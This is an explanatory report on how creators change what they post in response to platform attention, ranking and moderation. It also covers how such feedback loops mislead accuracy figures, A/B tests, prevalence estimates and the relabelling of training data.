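*Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) found much larger effects after a success. Using data on two billion Reddit posts, Srinivasan compared people whose post had just gone viral with the writers of randomly chosen posts that had not. A post counted as viral if it was in the top fifth, which took only 21 upvotes. In the following month, people whose post had gone viral posted 183% more often than before, going from about one post a month to three. On TikTok the increase was 190%. People who got over 500 upvotes responded about as strongly as those who got 21.

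The timing supports the view that going viral causes people to post more. Posting jumped the day after the viral post and then faded, whereas a slow growth in skill would have produced a steady rise. But posting had already risen slightly in the two days before the viral post, so new enthusiasm for Reddit might explain both the hit and the posting that followed.

Srinivasan therefore also ran an experiment, in which more than a thousand automated accounts added short, positive comments written by a language model to randomly chosen posts. Users whose posts received three comments published 15% more over the next week. Six comments had no effect. In the six-comment group, other Reddit users downvoted the comments more and were more likely to accuse the accounts of being bots. This may explain why six comments had no effect, though Srinivasan looked for an explanation only after seeing the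 result.

In a 2022 experiment, an Asian short-video platform boosted the exposure of some creators with fewer than a thousand followers. Hu, Huang and Zhang found in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development* that these creators received 266% more exposure than the control group and made 5.87% more videos. They also replied more often to comments on their own videos.

In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues report an experiment that changed what creators watched. For eight days in January 2021, a large video platform withheld a random 15% of its most popular creators from some users' feeds. Those users watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more videos. They may have had more time, or they may have found the competition less intimidating after seeing less popular accounts. The experiment could not separate these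 explanations, but it does show that a recommender can affect how much people upload by changing the videos it shows them, even if it treats their own videos exactly as before.

All the randomized experiments found that creators made more, but the effects are far smaller than the 183% increase that followed a viral post. Part of the viral effect may come from the enthusiasm that produced the post. A real audience may also motivate people more than three comments from strangers do.

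A platform's mix of content can change even if no creator changes style, because some creators may start posting more than others. Suppose 1,000 people write calm posts and 1,000 write angry ones, at one post a month each. A new ranking makes 300 of the angry writers go viral, and each of them then posts 183% more. Angry posts rise from 50% to about 61% of the total, although nobody writes differently. An engineer who sees this shift in the training data should check whether individual creators' posts have become angrier before concluding that creators have learned to be angry. The Polish party's report would pass that check if it is accurate, because it describes one author's posts over time.

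### What creators make next

The studies of attention say much less about what is in the additional posts:

| Setting | Measure of the later posts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter users with boosted tweets | Number only | No information on content |
| Reddit authors after a viral post | Average score | No change |
| TikTok creators after a viral video | Likes per view | About 20% higher |
| Reddit authors who received extra comments | Average score | No clear change |
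| Video users who saw fewer popular creators | Likes, comments and shares per video | No clear change |

These measures record how an audience received a post, so a party could replace policy proposals with insults and keep the same average score. Zeng and colleagues add that their comparison does not cleanly test quality, because the experiment also affected who uploaded at all. For ethical reasons, Srinivasan kept the bots away from news and politics, the subjects Facebook's researchers had heard the most complaints about.

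Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2024), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, measured content somewhat more directly, by counting removals. They matched Reddit users who had received positive feedback with similar users who had not, across 11 million posts. Users who received feedback then posted 2% more per day, their scores were 57% higher, and moderators removed 2% fewer of their posts. The drop in removals suggests that these users followed the rules more closely. But matching can only account for differences that the researchers could observe, and with a 57% gap in scores, the users who received feedback may already have been better writers.

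The exposure experiments also lacked the kind of incentive that Facebook had created. Facebook's points made some posts worth more than others, which gives a creator a reason to switch to those. Twitter multiplied the score of every tweet by the same number, so the experiment did not favour angry tweets over calm ones, though a boosted user could learn that people were paying more attention.

Awards are a better test because they single out one piece of work. For *Peer Awards Increase User Content Generation but Reduce Content Novelty* (2019), Burtch, He and colleagues bought Reddit Gold, an award users can give each other, and assigned it anonymously to randomly chosen posts. Recipients became 6.6% more likely to post again, and their posts were about 40% longer. Their new posts also resembled the awarded one more closely. An abstract of the work, *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation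 but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019), reports this greater similarity under three ways of comparing texts, one based on distinctive words and two on more abstract representations.

This is good causal evidence that recognition can change what people write, because the winning posts were chosen at random. The published version, *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, presents the result more favorably than the earlier title did. It covers awards to 905 users and finds the strongest effects among newer members, whose posts were already more novel than other people's. Reddit therefore still gained a larger supply of fairly novel posts.

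Artists responded in the opposite way. Huang, Kaul and Narayanan, in *Novelty in Content Creation*, ran a randomised experiment on a digital art-sharing network and used image recognition to measure how far new works differed from old ones. Artists who won an award then made work that was more novel than both the awarded piece and their earlier pieces. The result held under several ways of classifying the images.

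The two experiments differ in medium, community and measure, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. Artists may value originality and treat an award as permission to take risks, while a newcomer to a Reddit forum may treat one as a clue to what the forum likes. Whatever the reason, a platform cannot assume that creators will copy their own successes. Both experiments used awards, which feel different from a rise in views, and neither tested whether rewarding angry work produces more of it.

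Research from 2025 and 2026 has not closed this gap. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, used 5.2 million posts from 40 news organisations to study a later change in Facebook's ranking. They measured how visible news was but did not establish whether the organisations changed their posts in response. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a new thumbnail format that showed no significant benefit in tests before launch but a positive effect afterwards, perhaps because creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit it. The effect might equally have appeared because the recommender gave more exposure to videos that already suited the format.

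*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) found that people whose ideologies changed most had watched videos with more anger and grievance. The paper attributes this to creators using emotional intensity to win engagement, which the platform then rewards. This explanation may be right, but the finding is about what viewers watched, and viewers who were already becoming more extreme may have sought out angrier videos.

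*From Attention to Dialogue* (2026) did measure content over time, and its findings differ from the Polish account. It followed legislators' exchanges with members of the other party on Twitter in 2020 and 2021. Legislators who received engagement on these posts were more likely to continue the exchanges in later weeks. They also used more causal reasoning and expressed more positive emotion. The study is observational, so the legislators who drew engagement may have differed from the rest in other ways, and it could not distinguish engagement from their own side from engagement from the other. It also looked only at exchanges across party lines, whereas a party that attacks its rivals may be writing for its own supporters. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that engagement always makes politicians nastier.

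There is therefore strong causal evidence that attention leads people to post more, and moderate causal evidence that recognition changes what they post, though the direction of that change varies between communities. The claim that a ranking formula makes creators angrier still depends mainly on what publishers and political parties told Facebook. Twitter's design could test that claim with two changes. The platform would boost only some kinds of tweet for a random group of users, and researchers would compare what each group wrote next.

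## Measuring how much of the change the model caused

Creators respond to moderation and attention, but also to elections, fashions and other platforms. Before engineers retrain or replace a model, they need to know how much of the change in their data it caused. They can learn little about this from the accuracy figures they usually check first.

### How accuracy can rise while a filter gets worse

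Suppose 10,000 posts appear on a site each day and 100 of them are harmful. A new filter removes 90 of the harmful posts and, by mistake, 100 harmless ones. It classifies 9,890 posts correctly, an accuracy of 98.9%. Over the next few months, people who post harmful material learn to disguise it, and the filter catches only 40 of the 100. Harmless creators learn to avoid the words that trigger it, so wrongful removals fall to 20.

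The engineers still have their test set from before the launch. Its posts haven't changed, so the filter still scores 98.9% on it. They relabel a day of current posts without error and find that accuracy has risen to 99.2%. Both figures are correct, yet the number of harmful posts that stay up has grown from 10 to 60. Wrongful removals have fallen, but partly because some harmless creators have distorted their work to avoid them.

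Counting the two kinds of error separately would reveal this problem, but it would not help with a recommender at a stable point, where predictions already match the data they help produce. In simulations by Gower-Winter and colleagues, feedback sometimes reduced a model's error, and a standard alarm that responds only to rising error missed the drift caused by the model every time.

Engineers can estimate the feedback strength β by comparing the labels collected under successive models, but they can measure a model's effect more directly by deploying it for some people and not others.

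### What an A/B test misses

In an A/B test, a platform gives a random group of users a new version of something and compares them with users who keep the old version. An election or a school holiday affects both groups alike, so it doesn't distort the comparison. How creators adapt is harder to measure this way, because if only 5% of viewers get a new ranking, creators still reach about 95% of their audience through the old one and have little reason to change what they make.

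In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao of the gaming company Roblox define the resulting error as

Bias(*ρ*) = *τ*(*ρ*) − *τ*\*,

where *ρ* is the share of users who get the new model and *τ*(*ρ*) is the difference between the two groups in the test. *τ*\* is the effect of a full launch: the outcome with everyone on the new model, after users and creators have adapted to it, minus the outcome with everyone on the old one. A platform can't be in both states at once, so it never observes *τ*\* directly.

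The paper reports two cases. In the first, a platform introduced the thumbnail format to different groups of users in two phases, and both times the benefit appeared only after launch. In the second, changes to what a ranking algorithm optimises produced small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. The paper gives no effect sizes for either case, so we can't tell whether the bias was large enough to matter. Other things may also have changed between the test and the later analysis.

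Zheng and Zhao expect tests to undervalue new models in most cases, because a new model in a small test doesn't benefit from creators adapting to it. That is reasonable if creators adapt by improving their work, but if they adapt by gaming the model, tests can overvalue it.

In an invented example, a video site tests a ranking that favours videos with many comments, and it asks viewers whether each video was worth watching. At first the ranking promotes videos that started good discussions. After the full launch, creators start putting deliberate mistakes in their videos so that viewers will comment to correct them.

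| Invented example | Worth watching, old ranking | Worth watching, new ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on 5% of viewers | 60% | 62% | +2 points |
| Test on 50% of viewers | 58% | 59.5% | +1.5 points |
| Everyone on one ranking | 60% | 57% | −3 points |

The small test shows a gain of 2 points, but the full launch causes a loss of 3. The bias in the small test's estimate is therefore 2 − (−3) = 5 points, enough to reverse its sign.

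If the site had counted comments instead of asking viewers, the launch would have looked even better than the test. A higher figure after launch, as in the paper's two cases, can therefore come from gaming as well as improvement. A creator who redesigns a thumbnail for a new format may get more clicks for the same content.

### Staged rollout and separate training

Zheng and Zhao suggest increasing the new model's share in stages, including one in which each model serves half the users. If the measured effect changes as the share grows, adaptation may be the reason.

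In the invented example, the 50% stage would give a weak warning. The measured gain shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, but the worse ranking still scores higher because both groups watch videos by the same creators, whose deliberate mistakes annoy viewers on the old ranking too. The fall in satisfaction under the old ranking, from 60% to 58%, is a more useful clue because nobody changed that ranking. An unrelated event could also cause such a fall, so the engineers would need a comparison with somewhere the new ranking has had little influence, such as a country where most videos come from local creators. Staged rollout also takes time, because creators must notice the change and respond at each stage, and meanwhile half the audience may be using a worse system.

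The two models in a test also usually learn from the same pool of data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when one model benefits from data the other collects. If a new model shows people unfamiliar videos, the old model can learn from their reactions without the risk of showing those videos itself. In simulations with 100 users and 1,000 items, the worst of the ordinary tests overstated by nearly a factor of ten how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations.

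They also found signs of this in a real test that promoted recent content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the promotion, those whose viewing overlapped more with that of the countries with it engaged more with recent content. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if data from the countries with the promotion had influenced recommendations in the countries without it.

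Training each model only on data from its own group reduced the bias in the simulations. But each model then has less data, which may harm one model more than the other, and Zheng and Zhao warn that the infrastructure can be prohibitively expensive. Even with separate training, the same creators still make videos for both groups.

To separate creators as well, a platform has to divide its viewers and creators into isolated groups. Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, did this on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video platform. They randomly split viewers and creators into three groups, and viewers could see only creators in their own group. One group used a new algorithm for promoted videos and another used the old one. The third ran an ordinary test, with half its creators on each algorithm.

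For one of the three outcomes, the ordinary test found a significant gain from the new algorithm, while the comparison between the separate worlds found a significant loss. Adaptation did not cause this reversal. In the ordinary test, videos on the new algorithm competed with the others for the same slots and took 56% of them, and they also reached different kinds of viewers.

The experiment lasted eight days, which is probably too short for creators to change their work much. If it ran for several months, the same design would come closer to measuring *τ*\* than any of the other tests, because creators in each world could learn what its algorithm rewards. But each world has fewer videos to recommend and gives less precise results, engineers must maintain several versions of the platform, and a third of a market may not behave like the whole. Zhan and colleagues also developed a statistical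 correction that brought the ordinary test's results close to those from the separate worlds. It models how existing videos compete for exposure, so it would not account for creators making different videos.

### Sampling what people see

A platform also needs to know whether its users are seeing more harmful content than before. A rise in removals isn't enough to show this, because it can also result from more moderation or a policy change, as *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out. *Prevalence*, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, is more informative because it includes what the filter missed.

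Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) describes how the company estimates the share of all views on Facebook and Instagram that are of violating content. Meta samples views, and people label the post seen in each one. Sometimes two people review the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides. Because the estimate is a share of views, a violating post that a million people saw counts for much more than one that nobody saw. For some rules, Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely. It reports a 95% range, or only an upper limit if violations are very rare, and it excludes private messages. Google uses a similar measure for YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report*.

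Because violations are rare, a simple random sample contains few of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest instead samples more heavily from content that has many views or that a safety model scores as risky, then corrects for the unequal chances of selection. In three policy areas, using the risk scores made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample.

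The correction weights each group's violation rate by the group's size. Suppose a safety model rates 10,000 of a site's million daily views as risky, and reviewers check 500 of those and 500 of the rest. They find 100 violations in the risky group (20%) and one in the other (0.2%). The raw share, 101 out of 1,000, is far too high as an estimate of prevalence. Applying each rate to its whole group gives 2,000 violating views among the risky ones and 1,980 among the rest, for a prevalence of about 0.4%.

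Almost half of that estimate depends on a single post that the safety model rated safe. If the reviewers had missed it, the estimate would have fallen to 0.2%. As creators learn to fool the model, more of their posts will be like this one. The method still gives the right answer on average, but it becomes less precise as creators adapt, so a platform should watch the width of the range as well as the estimate. Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in typical configurations, and can usually detect a change of 5 to 6.5% in a policy area's average from week to week.

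Labelling that much by hand would be slow, so a language model does most of it, and people check a random sample. Dobi and colleagues report that the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy on posts that experts had labelled. It may still miss new disguises. If creators find a wording that gets past both the filter and the labelling model, measured prevalence will fall while real prevalence rises. The human checks therefore need to include posts that the labelling model passed.

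Meta's own figures show how changes in labelling can affect prevalence:

- In the second quarter of 2025, the reported prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose because Meta had improved its measurement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) states that views of such content had not actually increased.
- In the third quarter, prevalence rose for nudity and for violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow.
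- In the fourth quarter, nudity on Instagram went from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same reason.

Meta also announced in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence. The next, *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), states that nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That may be right, but some of the fall could come from the measuring tools if they changed over the same period. Meta could check by labelling one sample with both the old and new methods.

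Even with perfect labels, a platform can't tell from prevalence alone what caused a change. The same report attributes a rise in violent content on Facebook, from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, to events in the world, but the sampling method doesn't test that explanation. A platform would learn more by comparing prevalence across places that use different models. Like removal counts, prevalence leaves out harmless creators who give up on a subject. Engineers might also train on the prevalence samples, though the deployed model has already influenced what those samples contain.

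### Telling model-caused drift from other drift

Ordinary drift detectors don't show why data have changed, but the pattern of the change may help identify the cause. Barboza and colleagues found that changes with different causes left different patterns in simulated data. Gower-Winter and colleagues' method, CheckerBoard, changes the predictions on a schedule and checks whether the data change on the same schedule.

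Suppose a video site approves all uploads shorter than a minute and holds back all longer ones, then reverses the rule every 1,000 uploads. If creators respond to approval, short videos should become more common while the site approves them and less common while it doesn't. An election might also lead to more short videos, but it is unlikely to do so in step with the reversals. CheckerBoard compares the mix of data at the start and end of each period, then tests statistically whether the changes depend on which rule was in force.

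The method worked well in simulations when the feedback was strong. In one set of runs, in which approval made a type of content rarer, it detected the two strongest levels of feedback 100% and 94% of the time. It detected a weaker level half the time and the weakest only 4% of the time, which was less often than it raised a false alarm in runs without feedback (10%). Gower-Winter and colleagues had set the statistical test at a level that should produce false alarms about 1% of the time. Across all the experiments, the actual rate ranged from 0 to 20%, which they consider low.

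The researchers could find no real data with known model-caused drift, so they added artificial feedback to three real datasets. In the datasets on drinking water and loans, CheckerBoard detected nearly all of the feedback except the weakest. It failed completely on the credit card dataset, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. Harmful content on a large platform can be about as rare, so the method may also fail in moderation.

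The method has practical problems too. Each period must be long enough for creators to react, which may take weeks, but short enough that outside events don't hide the effect. The method also works poorly once creators have settled into a stable response to the deployed model, because the data then stop changing. The worst problem is that the platform must knowingly make wrong decisions. This is hard to defend if it means approving threats every other week, though it might be acceptable for ranking harmless videos.

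### One boosted video in 400

A platform may unintentionally cause drift by giving its recommender new data to learn from. Luo and colleagues explain the rise in late-night use after the "sleep reminder" campaign this way.

Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time for bed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, a large Chinese platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped for each user once one of the videos appeared in their feed. The platform serves an average user about 400 videos a day, so the campaign altered at most one recommendation in 400.

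The researchers compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, boosted users spent 2.18% more time on the app and 14.75% more time on it between 1 and 5 a.m. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six more weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Because the platform assigned users at random, this is strong evidence that the campaign caused the increase. As expected, users who never opened the app at night showed no effect.

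Luo and colleagues think that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that it adjusted their feeds after their reactions to the reminders revealed this. In support of this account, the effect persisted after the boost ended, and categories that often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign, such as games and anime, gained a larger share of recommendations. Time spent on live streams, which a different system handles, did not change.

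Other evidence fits less well. Users also became more likely to watch what the recommender showed them in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better choices within each category, but it could equally mean that users had become more eager to watch. They say they can't rule out an advertising effect, in which the celebrities made the platform more appealing. Their theory predicts the largest response among people who had already seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

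Two further details make the explanation less certain. During the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% in relative terms, while games' share rose by 3.9%. The recommender also takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later might have received a different mix of videos even if it had learned nothing.

The recommender's learning probably explains part of the effect, especially the part that lasted for weeks, but the experiment can't show how much. The platform could have settled the question by boosting the reminders for a third group while keeping that group's reactions out of the recommender's training data. If the third group's night use had risen just as much and for just as long, learning would not have been the cause. The control group also shared a recommender with the boosted users and may have picked up some of the same changes.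 If so, the true effect was larger than measured.

The warning signs below all have more than one plausible cause, and each needs a further check before anyone retrains the model.

| Warning sign | What it could mean | Check that tells the meanings apart |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the old test set is steady but complaints rise | Creators have found ways round the model, or users have become less tolerant | Label a random sample of current views under the old policy and count missed violations and wrongful removals separately |
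| Accuracy on fresh data rises | The model has improved, or people have moved towards what it predicts | Ask viewers to judge quality in a survey that doesn't affect ranking, and compare regions that use different models |
| Removals rise | More violations, stricter enforcement or a wider policy | Measure prevalence with the policy and the labelling method held fixed |
| Prevalence falls | Users see less harmful content, or the labellers miss more of it | Label one sample with the old and new methods, and have experts review posts that passed |
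| A test's gain grows as more users get the new model | Creators are improving their work, or gaming the measure | Have people who don't know the dates compare the same creators' posts from before and after |
| Results worsen in both groups of a test | Creators' response is harming both groups, or an outside event is | Compare with a region that has mostly its own creators and does not use the new model |
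| A drift alarm goes off | Creators are responding to the model, or the world has changed | Vary the ranking of harmless content on a schedule and see whether the data follow it |
| An effect outlasts the change that caused it | The recommender has learned from the change, or users have formed a habit | Keep a random group's reactions out of the training data |

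## Choosing what to relabel and whose judgement to use

Before engineers retrain a classifier, they have to choose which posts get new labels and who or what supplies them. Both choices affect whether the new training set contains any evidence of how creators have adapted.

### Which posts to label

Suppose a site gets 10,000 posts a day, 100 of them harmful, and creators have learned to evade its filter. The filter removes 40 harmful posts and 20 harmless ones, so 60 harmful posts stay up.

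| What reviewers label | Labels needed | Harmful posts found | Of those, missed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only removed posts | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| A random sample | 500 | about 5 | about 3 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 60 |

Labelling the removed posts is cheap and finds every wrongful removal, but it finds none of the successful disguises. A random sample includes disguises in the right proportion, but three examples are too few to teach a classifier much. Labelling everything by hand is usually too expensive. A platform can instead sample more heavily from posts that seem risky, as Pinterest does to measure prevalence, as long as engineers correct for the uneven sampling when they train the classifier.

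Statisticians call labels that exist only for some cases *selective labels*. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as

*Y* = *ZY*\*,

where *Y*\* is the true label, *Z* is 1 if someone observed it and 0 otherwise, and *Y* is what the data contain. If 1 means harmful, a harmful post that nobody reviewed enters the data as 0, exactly like a harmless one. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the fields with this problem, along with medical testing, lending and hiring.

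Engineers can correct for the missing labels under two conditions. Among posts that look alike in the data, the choice of which to review must not depend on the true label, and every kind of post must have some chance of review. A random sample meets both conditions by design. User reports don't meet them, because people who welcome harmful posts rarely report them. Reviewing only removed posts doesn't meet them either, because a well-disguised post then has no chance of review.

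Even a perfect random sample of current posts contains only what people made while the model was running. To see what the model changed, engineers need a *reference sample*, meaning content collected and labelled so that the deployed model influenced it as little as possible. They might use posts from before the launch, posts from a region without the model, or videos the recommender showed to people at random.

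None of these samples is entirely free of influence or fully up to date. Old posts lack current slang and events. Creators in another region may be avoiding a different platform's filter, as the film narrators who uploaded altered captions to YouTube probably were. Creators may still have designed randomly shown videos to suit the ranking. A reference sample is therefore more useful as a comparison than as the only training data. Engineers can match its posts with similar current ones and check whether the same labels still apply.

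### What each kind of judgement is evidence of

A trained reviewer's label is evidence of how a person applies a written rule to a post, which can be hard to do consistently. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TikTok guidelines that often run to tens of thousands of words, and lists low accuracy and inconsistency among the drawbacks of manual labelling. Labels also depend on how much context reviewers see, and the same is true when people rate a language model's answers.

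Clicks and watch time record what people did with the videos a platform showed them, in the positions where it showed them. A platform can also ask people directly in a survey whether a video was worth watching, which is closer to what most platforms say they want to know. But a survey records only the opinions of people who respond, and they may answer differently if they think it will affect their feeds.

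A label from the deployed model reflects what earlier labels taught it and adds no independent information about the post. A separate model can do better, especially if it reads the current rules. At TikTok, large models label videos offline to produce training data for the smaller models that moderate the live site. Chen and colleagues used a classifier trained on human labels for the clear cases and an agent for those with middling probabilities. The agent is a language model that can look up past examples, consult a fuller definition of a rule and zoom in on part of a frame.

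On test videos, the combination was 96.0% accurate for poor-quality content, 82.4% for sexually suggestive content and 78.4% for clickbait. TikTok uses such models alongside people in production, and Chen and colleagues report that this cut human labelling by 27% to 85%, depending on the type of violation, with no loss of quality.

The test sets make the models look more reliable than they would be without human review. About half the test videos were violations, compared with roughly 10% of the videos in TikTok's training data. If 10% of videos were violations and the error rates stayed the same, about half of the videos that the combination labelled sexually suggestive would be innocent. Sending only uncertain cases to the agent is also risky when creators adapt, because the agent never sees videos disguised well enough to get a very low risk score.

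A labelling model can also have a bias that its overall accuracy doesn't reveal. Researchers have mostly measured toxic comments with Google's Perspective tool, which closes at the end of 2026, and language models are likely to replace it. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared seven language models with the majority votes of crowd raters on news comments. All seven flagged too many comments that addressed someone as "you". Claude Haiku 5.5, which labelled 1.25 million comments, flagged 12% of the non-toxic ones without a "you" and 51% of the non-toxic ones with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%.

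Replies deep in a thread say "you" more often, so this bias changed how toxicity appeared to vary with depth. In Haiku's labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while in the crowd's labels it fell by 0.12. Yue and Vance also prove that good agreement with people would not rule out such an error. Even if a model scored 0.9 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, its labels could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. The crowd's votes aren't a perfect standard either, since the raters saw each comment without the one it answered, but Haiku's error grew when Yue and Vance gave it the earlier comment.

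If a platform trained a filter on such labels, the filter would penalise people for addressing each other, and some people would probably learn to avoid the word "you". Yue and Vance propose having people label a random sample of comments, where each comment's chance of selection is known, and using those labels to correct the model's results. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend. The method corrects averages and trends but not individual labels, so a platform that trained a filter on the model's labels would still pass on the bias.

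### How a model's own labels amplify its biases

The risks are greater when a model labels the data for its own successor. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives the example of a dataset of pictures of female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, where the pictures contain nothing that distinguishes the two. A classifier trained to make as few errors as possible labels every new picture "nurse". If engineers add enough of these pictures to double the dataset, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%, although the true share hasn't changed.

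They found the same effect in an experiment with photographs of everyday activities. In the activities associated with women in the dataset, 70% of the people were labelled female, but the first model predicted 90%. The researchers retrained it for 16 rounds on a mix of human labels and its own. The predicted share rose to 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels and to 97% when it supplied 80%. In activities associated with men, the bias grew in the opposite direction.

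The amplification isn't always large. In another test, half the pictures in the dataset were of dogs, and the share that the model labelled as dogs grew by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. Overall accuracy improved by about two points because the training set was growing, so engineers who watched only accuracy would have missed this small change.

Taori and Hashimoto derive an upper limit on the bias:

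((*m* + *k*) / *m*) × *δ*,

where *m* and *k* are the numbers of new human and model labels in each round, and *δ* is the most by which the first model's bias can differ from that of its training data. If the model supplies half the new labels, the limit is 2*δ*. If people supply only 5 labels for every 100 from the model, it is 21*δ*. This is a ceiling and not a forecast, and it holds only if *δ* doesn't grow as the dataset does. The analysis also assumes that nobody takes different photographs because of the model.

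### When creators respond to the model that labels them

Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, drop that last assumption. Their examples are college admissions and loans, but the analysis also applies to content if "accepting" a video means recommending it or leaving it up. Each round has four steps:

1. People see how the last model decided, and change their applications if acceptance is worth the cost.
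2. The model labels *N* of these adapted applications, using its own decisions as the labels.
3. Human experts label *K* other cases, where *K* is much smaller than *N*.
4. Engineers add both sets to the old data and retrain.

Xie and Zhang illustrate one round with a training set of two qualified and two unqualified people. Four new applicants adapt to the previous model. Three of them are now qualified, but the model labels all four as qualified. Experts add one qualified and one unqualified person. Seven of the ten examples now have a positive label, up from two of four, so the next model accepts more people. In the first version of the paper, acceptance rises from 0.50 to 0.58. The published version omits the 0.58 figure and gives only the 70% share of positive labels.

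With larger numbers, it is easier to see why a few human labels make so little difference. After each round, the share of positive labels in the training set is

(*n* × *old share* + *N* × *a* + *K* × *q*₀) / (*n* + *N* + *K*),

where *n* is the number of old labels, *a* is the model's acceptance rate and *q*₀ is the share of positives among the human labels. Suppose there are 2,000 old labels, half of them positive. The model labels 2,000 new applications and accepts 70%, while experts label 100 and accept half. The positive share rises from 50% to 59.8%. Without the experts it would have risen to 60.0%.

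The rise happens because the model turns a probability into a yes or no. Say a site recommends any video with at least a 50% chance of being good, and creators improve their videos just enough to reach 52%. About 52 of every 100 such videos are good, but the model labels all 100 as good. The next model learns from these labels that such videos are always good, so it accepts slightly worse ones too. Creators then have less reason to improve.

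Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises in every round, and that it approaches 100% if the ratio of human labels to model labels is below a threshold. The threshold depends on the population, the experts' bias and how hard it is to adapt, and they say its exact value is hard to calculate. Under further conditions, the share of people who are actually qualified falls after the first round of adaptation, though never below its starting level.

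In the main simulations, experts supplied 5 labels for every 100 from the model. Over about 15 rounds, acceptance kept rising, approaching 100% on several datasets, while the qualified share fell. Acceptance also rose with 10 or 30 human labels per 100, so the simulations don't establish a safe ratio. Some datasets were artificial and others came from credit and income records, but in all of them a formula determined how people adapted. The simulations are therefore a good check on the mathematics but provide little evidence of how fast the effect would appear on a real platform.

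The gap between acceptance and true quality also depends on the experts. If they are accurate or too generous, the gap grows from the start. If they are too harsh, the gap shrinks at first and may grow later, so a platform with overly harsh experts could retrain for several rounds before noticing a problem.

Xie and Zhang propose having the model assign labels at random in proportion to its estimates. Of the 100 videos with a 52% chance of being good, it would label about 52 as good. Some labels would be wrong, but the average would be right, so the labels would not push the next model to rate videos more generously. Taori and Hashimoto likewise found that models amplify bias less when their outputs resemble random draws from the training data. But this method preserves any bias the experts have, so a group of creators they underrate would stay at a disadvantage.

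### If creators game the model instead

Xie and Zhang assume that an applicant who looks better after adapting has become better, and that a given set of features always implies the same chance of being qualified. Huang and colleagues instead let people choose between improving and gaming at each of several stages. If creators game the model, Xie and Zhang's repair fails too.

Suppose creators reach the 52% score by adding popular search terms to their descriptions, and only 30 of the 100 videos are good:

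| Source of the labels | Labelled good, if creators improved | Labelled good, if creators gamed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's yes-or-no decisions | 100 | 100 |
| The model's labels, assigned in proportion to its estimates | 52 | 52 |
| Reviewers, on 100 similar videos that nobody adapted | 52 | 52 |
| Reviewers, on the current 100 videos | 52 | 30 |

Only reviewers who look at current videos notice the gaming, but Xie and Zhang also assume that human labels come from unadapted content, in effect a small reference sample. In an appendix, they consider drawing the human labels from adapted applications instead. Acceptance is then at least as high in every round, and it still tends to 100% when there are too few human labels. People in their model really have improved, so experts find more of them qualified and add more positive labels.

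Which content people should label depends on how creators adapt. If creators improve their content, labels on unadapted content do more to limit the model's growing leniency, but if they game the classifier, labels on current content are essential. A platform that doesn't know which is happening should collect some of each. If reviewers rate current videos lower than reference videos with the same features, gaming is a likely cause, though a change in what the features mean could produce the same result.

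### Users who try to steer their recommendations

A platform might rely on what its users do instead of on reviewers or labelling models, but users may also act with the algorithm in mind.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The player chose songs at random whatever people clicked, so only the instructions differed. Participants told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time.

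The participants may just have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the people told about listening time rated fewer songs than those told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention likes. This isn't decisive, because being told that listening time matters more could suggest that likes matter less.

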